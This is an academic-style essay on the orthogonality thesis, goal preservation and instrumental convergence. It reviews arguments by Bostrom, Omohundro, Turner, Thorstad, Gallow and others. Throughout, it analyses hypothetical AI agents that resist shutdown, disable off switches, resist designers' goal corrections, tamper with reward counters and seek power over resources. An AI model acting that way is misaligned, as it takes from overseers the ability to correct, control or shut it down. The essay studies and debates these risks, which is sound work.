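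Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist. He excludes goals too complex for the agent to process and goals about the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid. He argues that anyone who denies the claim for a particular goal, such as maximising paperclips, must believe that no efficient algorithm with that goal could exist, and that a rich society would fail to build one even if it tried for a million years.

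In one argument, Armstrong imagines an Oracle, a machine that answers questions about the world with superhuman accuracy. Suppose we connect it to a much simpler machine that queries it for the number of paperclips each available plan would produce, then carries out the plan with the highest number. The combined system is a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must explain why nobody could build an Oracle, or why its predictions would stop working when used to make paperclips.

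Another of Armstrong's proposals is less convincing. A person with a gun to their head will put all their intelligence into a task they do not care about, so he suggests building the threat into a machine. A simple component would count paperclips and threaten to erase a clever component if there were too few. But the clever component's goal would be to survive, and disabling the counter might achieve that better than making paperclips.

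These arguments are about what could exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong argues mainly against an extreme opponent, who thinks every superintelligence humans design must end up with one of a small set of goals. A more moderate opponent could accept that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible but think it very unlikely that any realistic process would produce one.

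*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives one reason to think that caring about only one thing is irrational or mad. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. On this view, intelligence and values develop together, and classical decision theory only assumes that they are sharply separate. This is plausible for animals, but Dung points out that designers choose the reward separately in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes. The same method can train systems to pursue very different rewards, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because doing so collected points. Dung leaves open whether a designer could use just any reward to train an agent to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

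### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal, but argue that it is plausible only for that kind of intelligence. They criticize an argument that combines the thesis with a second premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and concludes that AI threatens human survival. They argue that this second premise is plausible only for general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do, including reflecting on goals. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

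Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved Go program. Existing Go programs play better than any human, but they are harmless because they consider nothing beyond the board. The improved program would have to think more widely to be dangerous. It might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of these thoughts could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a small child can see this, and may let the child win.

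Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider a thought is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligent machine could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would lead it to reject the idea. It could also consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means the number of Go games the machine wins, the claim is false, because the killing makes no difference when the number of wins is held equal. If the claim means instead that the killing would break the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree and not care.

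Häggström concludes that the whole argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A machine trying to win at Go has reason to think about bank robbery and power cuts because they are relevant to winning, so the line between these thoughts and irrelevant ones isn't arbitrary. He sees the machine's rigidity as steadfastness and compares it to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. The comparison is imperfect, since many addicts wish they could stop, while a paperclip maximizer has no competing desire.

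Müller and Cannon are right that a machine with superhuman abilities in every field would be good at moral reasoning, and Dung agrees that it might write the best papers in ethics. But the orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence is independent of final goals, which is compatible with a machine having this skill. An atheist can become an expert on Catholic doctrine without wanting to go to Mass. Müller and Cannon still need to show that a machine with an excellent understanding of morality would want to act on it.

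### What a moral realist must add

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. A realist may expect an intelligent machine to discover moral truths as it would discover mathematical ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But calling a machine a "genuine moral agent" already assumes that it responds to moral truths, and a paperclip maximizer might not.

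Häggström sets out what else has to be true. He calls the combination a "tall order":

- Objective moral truths exist.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He admits that if all of these hold, most of his reasoning fails and we should expect a superintelligent paperclip maximizer to give up its goal. *A Theory of Justice* and *Reasons and Persons* do not settle whether it would, because a preference can be irrational even if not every clever agent would abandon it.

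Philosophers disagree about these claims. Dung cites a 2020 survey that included specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. About 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

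Internalism may not help the realist anyway. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but have no wish to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that the professor is making a sincere moral judgement when calling lying wrong. Perhaps the professor is only reporting what other people call wrong. Dung applies the same reasoning to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but does not imply that it would spare anyone. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only agents who are psychologically normal or fully rational, or that other motives can outweigh them.

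A realist who predicts that a clever agent will become good therefore has to connect intelligence itself with moral motivation. The philosopher Alan Gewirth thought logic could make this connection, because every agent needs freedom and well-being to act, so it must claim a right to them, and consistency then requires it to grant other agents the same right. A paperclip maximizer can reject the step from needing these things to claiming a right to them. It needs freedom to make paperclips, just as it needs steel, but it does not have to believe that anyone owes it either.

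Dung discusses a more empirical proposal by the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation may be closely connected with learning to respond to evidence in general. If so, removing one ability might damage the other, and an intelligent paperclip maximizer could be less likely to arise, though still possible. Dung replies that an agent can recognise moral features without caring about them. The evidence from psychopaths also comes from human brains, so it is weak evidence about machines that learn differently.

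Even a machine that became moral might not be good for humans. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) notes that a powerful utilitarian AI could decide that humans use too much space and energy, and that replacing them with AIs would produce more pleasure. An AI that followed Kant would refuse to lie to people or kill them, but it might not care whether they flourished. Häggström recalls a compromise that Bostrom proposed in his book *Superintelligence* in case maximising pleasure turns out to be the correct morality. Machines could convert almost all of the accessible universe into matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, and leave the Milky Way for humans and other animals.

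## Would it grow tired of its goal, or change it?

An agent could lose its goal without judging it to be a mistake. People give up the violin because practising bores them, and living in a foreign city for a few years can change what they want from life. It is natural to expect that a machine would also get bored after making a trillion paperclips, or find something it would rather do.

### Boredom

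The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that anyone who lived long enough would become bored. His 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case* is named after a Janáček opera in which an elixir has kept a singer alive for 300 years. She no longer cares about anything and refuses a second dose.

Williams explains her state in terms of categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living, such as wanting to see a child grow up. The desire to eat when hungry is not categorical, because nobody stays alive in order to get hungry and then eat. Gorman (2016) reconstructs the argument as follows in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*. Any categorical desire runs out in a finite time, and one person can acquire only finitely many. Someone who lives forever will therefore run out of them, and the boredom that follows is an accurate response to having nothing left to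 do.

Gorman doubts that every such desire runs out. A painter can want to paint her best picture yet, succeed, and then want the same thing again. But people need each new attempt to differ from the last in some interesting way. A musician who had mastered every instrument could keep inventing new ones, but would probably not care about learning a trumpet with a slightly longer bell. Gorman concludes that whether an immortal person would become hopelessly bored depends on their psychology.

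A paperclip maximizer escapes Williams's argument more easily than the painter does. Its goal never runs out, and it does not need the next paperclip to be interesting. Even if it used up all the metal it could reach, it would still have paperclips to guard and repair, because on Yudkowsky's definition each one counts for more the longer it lasts.

Another argument for expecting boredom is that it is useful. An agent that always repeats the best method it knows will never find a better one, so an intelligent agent has to divide its time between using what it knows and looking for improvements. Boredom prompts people to look, and a clever machine might need something similar.

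Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that boredom is only one way to make an agent explore, and not the most efficient. Boredom may have evolved because trying new things helped our ancestors, but people now value novelty for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer would look for better methods only while it expected the search to lead to more paperclips than using the methods it already had.

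Suppose the machine makes 1,000 paperclips a day, and spending a day on research instead has a 10% chance of revealing a method that makes 10 more per day. On average, the research adds one paperclip to every later day but means making 1,000 fewer now, so it increases the total only if more than 1,000 days of production remain. Once that is no longer true, the machine uses the best method it has found until the end, whereas a person with 1,000 days left to live would still want some variety.

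Critics of Yudkowsky's essay object that an efficient searcher avoids searching the same place twice, which looks just like boredom, but the resemblance lasts only as long as the search. Yudkowsky may also overstate how much novelty people want. One reader pointed out that some people still enjoy a racing game after playing it thousands of times, and Yudkowsky accepts that nobody should get bored with breathing or thinking. The paperclip maximizer differs from people in that it would never tire of anything.

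### Gandhi's pill

A machine that could rewrite its own program might change its goal on purpose. The usual argument that it would not is a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the version told by erratio, a writer on the discussion forum LessWrong, Gandhi can take a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him and leave his other values unchanged. He refuses, even though he would feel no guilt afterwards, because he does not want his future self to do things he objects to now.

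Bostrom's argument for what he calls goal-content integrity has the same structure. An agent is more likely to pursue its present terminal goal in the future if it still has that goal, so it has an instrumental reason now to prevent the goal from changing. The argument does not apply to instrumental goals, and a paperclip maximizer would switch from steel to brass as soon as brass was the better choice. Bostrom adds that keeping its goal can matter more to a machine than its own survival. A paperclip maximizer could accept deletion if exact copies of it continued its work, but if it survived with a different goal, it would no longer make paperclips.

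Gandhi is a slightly misleading example, though. He believes murder would still be wrong even if he stopped thinking so, which gives him a moral reason to refuse the pill. A paperclip maximizer may have no moral beliefs at all. A better comparison is an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure. He would refuse a pill that would make him give his money away, and he needs no moral belief to do so. Both men judge a change in their aims by the aims they have now.

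People don't always follow this principle. They go to university knowing it may change what they value. Many of their wishes are also conditional. Parfit mentions someone who wants to swim when the moon rises, but only if they still want to then. If a pill removed that wish in the afternoon, the swimmer would lose nothing. Gandhi's wish that nobody be murdered, however, does not depend on what he will want later. To predict whether a machine would protect its goal, we need to know which kind of wish the goal resembles.

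### Judging the future by today's goal or tomorrow's

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this difference into mathematics. They modelled agents that can replace their own utility function at any step. An agent rates a plan by adding up the utility it expects at each future step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it multiplies each step's utility by a factor γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, utility one step away counts for 0.9 of its full value, and utility two steps away for 0.81. The paper compares three kinds of agent:

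- A hedonistic agent rates each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent rates the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if no change to itself could affect them.
- A realistic agent rates the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts how a change would affect its later actions.

Suppose an agent that values paperclips has enough wire to make 100 paperclips or 100 staples tomorrow. Tonight it can take a pill that would make it value staples instead. The table leaves out the scale and the factor γ, and counts one point per paperclip under the paperclip goal and one point per staple under the staple goal.

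| Choice | What the agent actually makes | Hedonistic rating | Ignorant rating | Realistic rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the pill | 100 paperclips | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Take the pill | 100 staples | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The realistic agent refuses the pill, because by its present goal 100 paperclips are better than none. The ignorant agent sees no difference between taking the pill and refusing it, since it expects to keep making paperclips either way, so it might take the pill by accident and end up with nothing it now values.

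The hedonistic agent also sees no difference, but it correctly predicts what will happen. It expects 100 staples and expects to value them as much as it now values paperclips. If a staple needed only half as much wire as a paperclip, the agent would expect 200 staples and would take the pill.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than switch to a utility function that is always 1, which leaves it completely satisfied whatever happens. When the discount factor γ is 0.9, this gives it a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible score. In their example, a chess program discovers a bug in the text interface it uses to enter moves, and the bug lets it replace its goal with one that gives every position the highest score. After that it has no reason to play well, and only needs to make sure that nobody changes the goal back.

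Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function. Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that changes itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. A realistic agent may still rewrite its program, for instance to run faster, but not in a way that it expects to result in fewer paperclips.

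Bostrom's argument works for an agent that judges the future by its present goal and understands what a change to itself would do. The paperclip maximizer meets the first condition by definition, since it ranks actions by how many paperclips it expects, whatever it might want later. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent also meets the second. A machine that did not yet understand its own program could accidentally lose its goal while repairing itself.

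In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow considers an agent whose desires are chosen at random and calculates that instrumental rationality biases it towards keeping them. This bias makes the agent more likely to keep its desires but does not guarantee that it will.

An agent that preserves its goal may still not behave as its designers intended. A machine whose goal is a high reading on a paperclip counter could keep that goal forever and jam the counter instead of making paperclips. It would also resist designers who tried to correct a badly specified goal. Designers often give a learning system an artificial form of boredom by making it try random actions now and then, so that it does not get stuck with a mistaken picture of the world. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent may delete this routine, because random actions usually lower its expected utility.

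### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but they deny that instrumental rationality requires the agent to keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes this kind of rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. It does not include choosing the ends themselves for good reasons, and the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to apply even to an agent that never chooses its ends that way.

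Philosophers disagree about what instrumental rationality requires. Suppose a woman intends to catch the seven o'clock train and knows that she must set an alarm to do so. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality requires her to set the alarm because she has this goal. On the wide-scope reading, which Southan and colleagues rely on, rationality requires only that she either set the alarm or give up her goal. The wide-scope reading has an advantage when the goal is bad. It doesn't require a would-be poisoner to buy poison, because he can abandon the murder instead.

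Suppose a machine makes paperclips all Monday, takes a pill at midnight that changes its goal to making staples, and makes staples all Tuesday. Southan and colleagues argue that the machine never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time. They conclude from this timing problem that dropping a goal is not instrumentally irrational.

An obvious reply is that the machine goes wrong just before midnight, when it still wants paperclips but chooses an action that will prevent them. Southan and colleagues agree that it is normally irrational to ensure now that one will lack the necessary means later, but they make an exception when the means given up is the goal itself. By the time the paperclips fail to appear, the machine no longer has the goal of making them, so it has not failed at anything it is trying to do.

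This exception is hard to limit. Suppose the machine also burns down its paperclip factory a minute before it takes the pill. The fire prevents only paperclips it would have made on Tuesday, when it will no longer want them, so the same reasoning seems to excuse the fire. Yet destroying a factory while wanting what it produces seems clearly instrumentally irrational.

Critics on LessWrong object that the argument describes an extremely short-sighted agent. Suppose a machine can choose between two actions that each produce 10 paperclips today, but one of them also changes its goal to making cakes. If the machine cares only about the paperclips its current action produces, the two actions are equally good. If it cares about its lifetime total and could make 10 a day for another 99 days, keeping the goal yields 1,000 paperclips and changing it yields 10.

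Southan answered that foresight makes no difference. An agent can foresee both that it will stop making paperclips and that it will no longer want them, and instrumental rationality doesn't require it to count this as a loss. Southan added that this is not a prediction that any agent will drop its goal, and that a superintelligence might have other reasons to keep one.

This argument treats the machine's goal like the wish to swim when the moon rises, which matters only while it lasts. But a paperclip maximizer's utility function counts the paperclips made on Tuesday whatever the machine wants on Tuesday, so an agent that didn't mind losing those paperclips would have a different utility function. The timing problem therefore gives us no reason to expect a paperclip maximizer to take the pill. It does weaken the broader claim that any rational agent will protect its goal just because it has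 one, since an agent's goals might all matter to it only while it has them, like the swimmer's wish.

### Learning more about the world

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues for change more directly in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance, but philosophers usually use the word for an agent that decides which principles to live by. Totschnig argues that a general AI could be autonomous in this second sense and might well change its final goal as its understanding of the world developed. He thinks the usual argument against this relies on questionable assumptions about the nature of goals and values.

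New knowledge can make a goal unclear or impossible to apply. If designers build a machine to save as many souls as possible and it concludes that there are no souls, it can no longer use that goal to decide what to do. Even "paperclip" may need interpretation. A machine that learned the word from photographs of steel paperclips would have to decide whether a plastic one counts, or one too small to hold paper.

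Bostrom suggests that an agent in this position might translate its old goal into new terms. But when several translations fit the old goal equally well, the goal doesn't determine which one to adopt. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not resolve this, because their agents start with a utility function that already assigns a number to everything that could happen.

A machine with a clear and workable goal has a less obvious reason to replace it. If the machine preferred a new goal because it was better by some standard, then that standard was already guiding its choices and looks like its real terminal goal. If it used no standard, the change would be arbitrary. People do seem to revise their deepest aims without using a fixed standard, and a machine whose values were as loosely organised as ours might do the same, but it would not be a single-goal agent to begin with.

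### When changing the goal serves the goal

An agent can sometimes advance its goal by giving it up. A commenter on erratio's post imagines Alex, who has a talent for painting but values only good music, and Beth, who has a talent for composing but values only good paintings. If they could swap goals, Alex would want to paint and Beth would want to compose, which would serve both of their original goals better. They could also agree to work for each other without swapping, but then each would have to trust the other to keep working. According to Bostrom, an agent may also do better to delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of storage and almost never affects a decision.

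The economist James Miller, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Häggström describe a machine that changes its goal because other agents can see that goal. The machine first rewrites its program so that humans can read the goal more easily, without changing the goal's plain-language meaning. Later it considers the risk of blackmail, since anyone who could credibly threaten to destroy many paperclips could force it to act against its interests. It therefore changes its utility function so that giving in to blackmail would enormously reduce its utility, and it makes the change in a way that potential blackmailers will believe.

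Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy 500 paperclips unless the machine hands over enough wire to make 100. An ordinary paperclip maximizer that believes the threat gives in, because losing 100 is better than losing 500. If the machine adds a penalty of 1,000 for giving in, doing so would lower its utility by 1,100 under the new utility function, so it refuses. A blackmailer who can see the penalty has nothing to gain from making the threat. Someone might still make the threat and carry it out. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected loss is 25 paperclips, compared with the 100 it would otherwise have lost. The change serves the machine's original goal whenever that chance is below 20%.

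This does not contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because the blackmailer violates one of the theorem's assumptions. In Everitt and colleagues' model, events in the world can depend on what the agent does there, but not on the changes it makes to itself. A blackmailer who reads the agent's utility function before deciding whether to threaten it makes the threat depend on such a change.

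The machine in this example judges the future by its present goal, as Bostrom's argument assumes, and for that reason it stops being a pure paperclip maximizer. It now has a second terminal goal of refusing blackmail, which it will follow even when giving in would save 400 paperclips.

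## Does having any goal at all lead to wanting power?

A paperclip maximizer that keeps its goal still needs steel, electricity and time, and other agents can withhold all of these. Two ordinary intuitions lead to opposite predictions about what it will do. Power helps with almost any goal, from curing malaria to opening a second flower shop, so we might expect an ambitious agent to want as much of it as possible. But most people settle for a modest amount of power and never try to seize more, so we might expect the agent to do the same.

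### Why almost any goal seems to need survival and resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve their own abilities, unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Omohundro calls them "drives", and his usual example is a chess-playing robot. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stop anyone turning it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the argument to resources. Most goals require matter and computation, and an agent with more of them can usually achieve a better outcome.

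The argument does not assume a survival instinct. An article in Scientific American describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He lists five means that suit a very wide range of goals: survival, goal preservation, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He considers the objection that people accumulate much of their wealth for status, mates and influence, so a machine without those social motives might stop once it had enough computers to run on. He replies that advanced technology could turn almost any matter into something useful for almost any goal. Acquiring matter could also take very little effort, since a single self-copying space probe could begin settling a large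 part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about one small region could use distant resources to defend it or to calculate better ways of running it.

Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent that starts late may find that rivals have already taken everything within reach, and an agent with good advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

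Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves the program searches. This is true of ordinary chess and Go programs. But a paperclip maximizer chooses among actions in the world, including guarding its off switch.

### Money and the bank robbery

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of this argument often run together. Each is stronger than the one before:

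- Some means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

Thorstad illustrates the gaps between these claims with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he pursues it at least enough to hope for a monthly salary. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Very few people seek control of the whole world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

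His example does not transfer to a paperclip maximizer. If we put the machine in his place and still assume it would get away with the robbery, its only reason not to rob is the time the robbery takes. It has no concern for fairness to weigh against the money. If money would help this agent, it will take the money whenever the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks and risks.

Thorstad is arguing against a claim about intelligent agents in general, however, and many of them may have several values. Having several values would not be enough to make them safe. Suppose an agent gains one unit of utility per paperclip and loses a million units if it robs a bank. It would refuse to rob the bank for half a million paperclips but would do it for two million. Thorstad calls this kind of problem "rapid swamping". An agent may object to disempowering humanity, yet value something else so much that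 an achievable amount of it outweighs the objection. If the agent's utility from paperclips could never exceed a million units, it would not rob the bank for any number of them. A second value therefore restrains an agent reliably only if it has enough weight, or if the utility the agent can get from everything else is limited.

Thorstad questions whether real systems will have such badly balanced values. He points out that a machine could have slightly wrong values, such as caring a little too much about people drinking green tea, without being any threat. He thinks predictions of catastrophe need an argument that the errors will be much larger, and he doubts that existing arguments show this, partly because of how a language model answered his questions.

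### A theorem about most goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose, for example, that an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a utility for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. Three of the four require staying on, so there is a 3/4 chance that the agent does best by staying on. If staying on led to 999 outcomes, the chance would be 99.9%.

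The theorem does not require utilities to be drawn independently. Any four different utilities, such as 1, 2, 5 and 9, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the 9 on one of the three outcomes reachable by staying on. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They start with any set of goals, shuffle which outcome gets which value, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. They prove that when one option contains a copy of everything another offers, plus more, at least as many shuffled versions favour the larger option as favour the smaller one.

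They define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If we draw each outcome's utility uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the shutdown position has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The position with three outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. In this sense, an agent with money has more power than one in a locked cell, because it can achieve many more goals.

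The results on shutdown concern agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues illustrate them with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single frozen state, while a living player can reach thousands of others. For most ways of assigning rewards to these states, the best strategy avoids immediate death, even though most of these assignments look nothing like the game's actual scoring.

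Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only perfect decision-makers in finite models. They only conjecture that such agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, and they describe a model in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to agents that learn their behaviour. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that even the broader theorems describe tendencies across many goals rather than the behaviour of any particular agent, and that Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise their reward.

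We don't need to count goals for the paperclip maximizer, because we already know its goal. If it makes 1,000 paperclips a day, it has a reason to resist an owner who wants to scrap the factory, but a reason to help one who wants to replace the maximizer with a machine that makes 1,200 a day from the same wire.

### Does the number of outcomes predict anything?

Thorstad argues that the theorem does not support the claim that machines will seek power to the point of catastrophe. An agent that was already trying to take over the world would have a reason to resist shutdown, but this does not show that an agent would try to take over in the first place. An agent with a harmless goal can also seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales will try to put itself in a good position to save them.

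He next objects to the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless internal states in which the agent counts sheep, and which it can never leave. Dreamland contains nine outcomes, and staying on still leads to three. By the reasoning that gave staying on a 3/4 chance before, the agent now has a 3/4 chance of preferring Dreamland, which holds nine of the twelve outcomes. If we accept this prediction, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if we reject it because a sensible agent would see little difference between one dream and another, we admit that the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

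A defender of the theorem could answer that the worrying goals are about the outside world, where nine kinds of dream make no difference. That is true of the paperclip maximizer, since the number of paperclips is the same whichever dream occurs. But this answer assumes something about what agents want, and much of the theorem's appeal was that it seemed to hold without any such assumption.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffled goals tell us much about real ones. He imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street, where he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, then 18 of the 24 ways of assigning these values would make him a criminal, the same proportion that favoured staying on in the four-outcome case. Yet adding crimes to the list does not make him more likely to hurt her. His values came from his upbringing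 and his capacity to learn from it, and could not easily have come out shuffled. Thorstad expects something similar of an intelligent machine with reasonably good training. Turner and colleagues partly agree, noting that designers usually try to specify a good goal. Counting is therefore informative only to the extent that agents get their goals more or less at random.

### What if desires really were random?

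Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, has randomly chosen desires, and asks what follows. Before her desires are chosen, we have no reason to expect her to like one outcome more than another, and learning how much she likes one outcome wouldn't help us predict how much she likes the others.

Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, faces a single choice between two acts. Gallow proves that she is equally likely to prefer either, because any set of desires that favours one act has an equally probable mirror image, with likes and dislikes swapped, that favours the other. If the acts are staying on and accepting shutdown, we should therefore give no better than even odds that she chooses to stay on. Her desires are just as likely to be better satisfied by a world without her, which is surprising if we picture her as having a project that her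 death would interrupt.

Gallow does find three biases. Besides the bias towards keeping her desires, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that could lead to many outcomes has an expected utility that averages over all of them, so it is usually middling. An act with one sure outcome is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three acts, Sia has about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of choosing each. With any three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, however much it leaves to luck. This bias may not favour survival, because the future could be less predictable with a novel and disruptive agent in it.

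The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one. If she is equally likely to want any of them most, there is a 90% chance that she will pass up the first. This bias can be strong, but Gallow argues that it differs from a desire to survive. He imagines a game in which Sia can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, if Sia settles on a whole plan at the start, she will probably play, because many more of the possible plans begin with playing.

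A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that comparing two complete plans misses the point of instrumental convergence, because almost all the best plans might begin with the same step, such as improving one's technology, even if any two plans are equally likely to beat each other. The four-outcome case shows how this can happen. Shutdown has an even chance of beating any one of the three outcomes available by staying on, but only a one-in-four chance of beating all three. Gallow replied that a step which opens up more plans benefits from this effect, but that those plans may also leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example.

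Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues about the arithmetic more than their conclusions suggest, but they disagree about how often taking power leaves the most choices open. Gallow points out that a world without people might contain fewer choices, because other agents keep presenting us with decisions. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

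### More resources rather than what?

Random desires are a poor model of the paperclip maximizer, but an agent with a single fixed goal won't necessarily seek power. Gallow imagines an artificial agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stockpiling weapons or redesigning her own mind would only delay the delivery.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks the whole argument needs a better account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, we need to know what the action is being compared with, and the answer can't always be doing nothing. Sharadin describes a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin solves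 such puzzles by always naming the alternative, so doing nothing promotes Artie's goal compared with telephoning the department.

Some alarming claims about what an agent has reason to do become harmless once we state the alternative. Whatever Brett wants, he probably has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. That is no reason to fear him unless those are likely to be his only choices. Similarly, almost any agent has a reason to acquire vast resources rather than none, but it will usually have the option of acquiring a moderate amount. The danger would come from almost any agent having a reason to acquire vast resources rather than moderate ones, and Sharadin thinks this is not the case. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

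Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like one in which the goal is achieved. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world in which it has counted 99% of the grains is closer to its goal than one in which it has counted half. But a world in which the agent merely owns more is no closer, unless owning things is part of the goal.

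The paperclip maximizer has what Sharadin calls an open-ended goal, for which extra resources always seem useful. He says nobody has shown that such goals are common among possible agents. He adds that having resources is different from pursuing them. He would happily own many millions of dollars but would rather not spend his life pursuing them. An attempt to acquire vast resources can also fail in ways that a modest plan cannot.

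Both replies are reasonable, but the second is not very reassuring about this machine. Its goal has no finishing point, so it is more useful to ask how many paperclips an action can be expected to produce than whether the action makes success more likely. Suppose a modest plan yields a billion paperclips for certain, while an attempt to seize the world's steel yields a trillion if it works and none if it fails. The attempt yields more paperclips on average whenever its chance of success is above 0.1%. An agent that valued only the square root of the number of paperclips would need a chance above about 3.2%. Pursuing power does have a downside, as Sharadin insists, but an agent that always wants more paperclips will accept a very low chance of success when the possible gain is this large.

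### When near-absolute power is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the convergence claim. He defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Given a choice between two positions, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the one that offers every lottery the other does and some more. If that position extends the range in every direction, as extra money might, an agent with any preferences at all is practically certain to choose it.

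On this definition, survival is usually worth having. An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, while a surviving agent could get roughly the same result by doing nothing, and also has other options. Part of the disagreement with Gallow is over whether to treat those two results as the same. Sia might care whether an outcome came about through her death or her inaction, in which case they are different outcomes for her. Tarsney's simplification, which treats them as the same, suits a paperclip maximizer well because it cares only about the paperclips.

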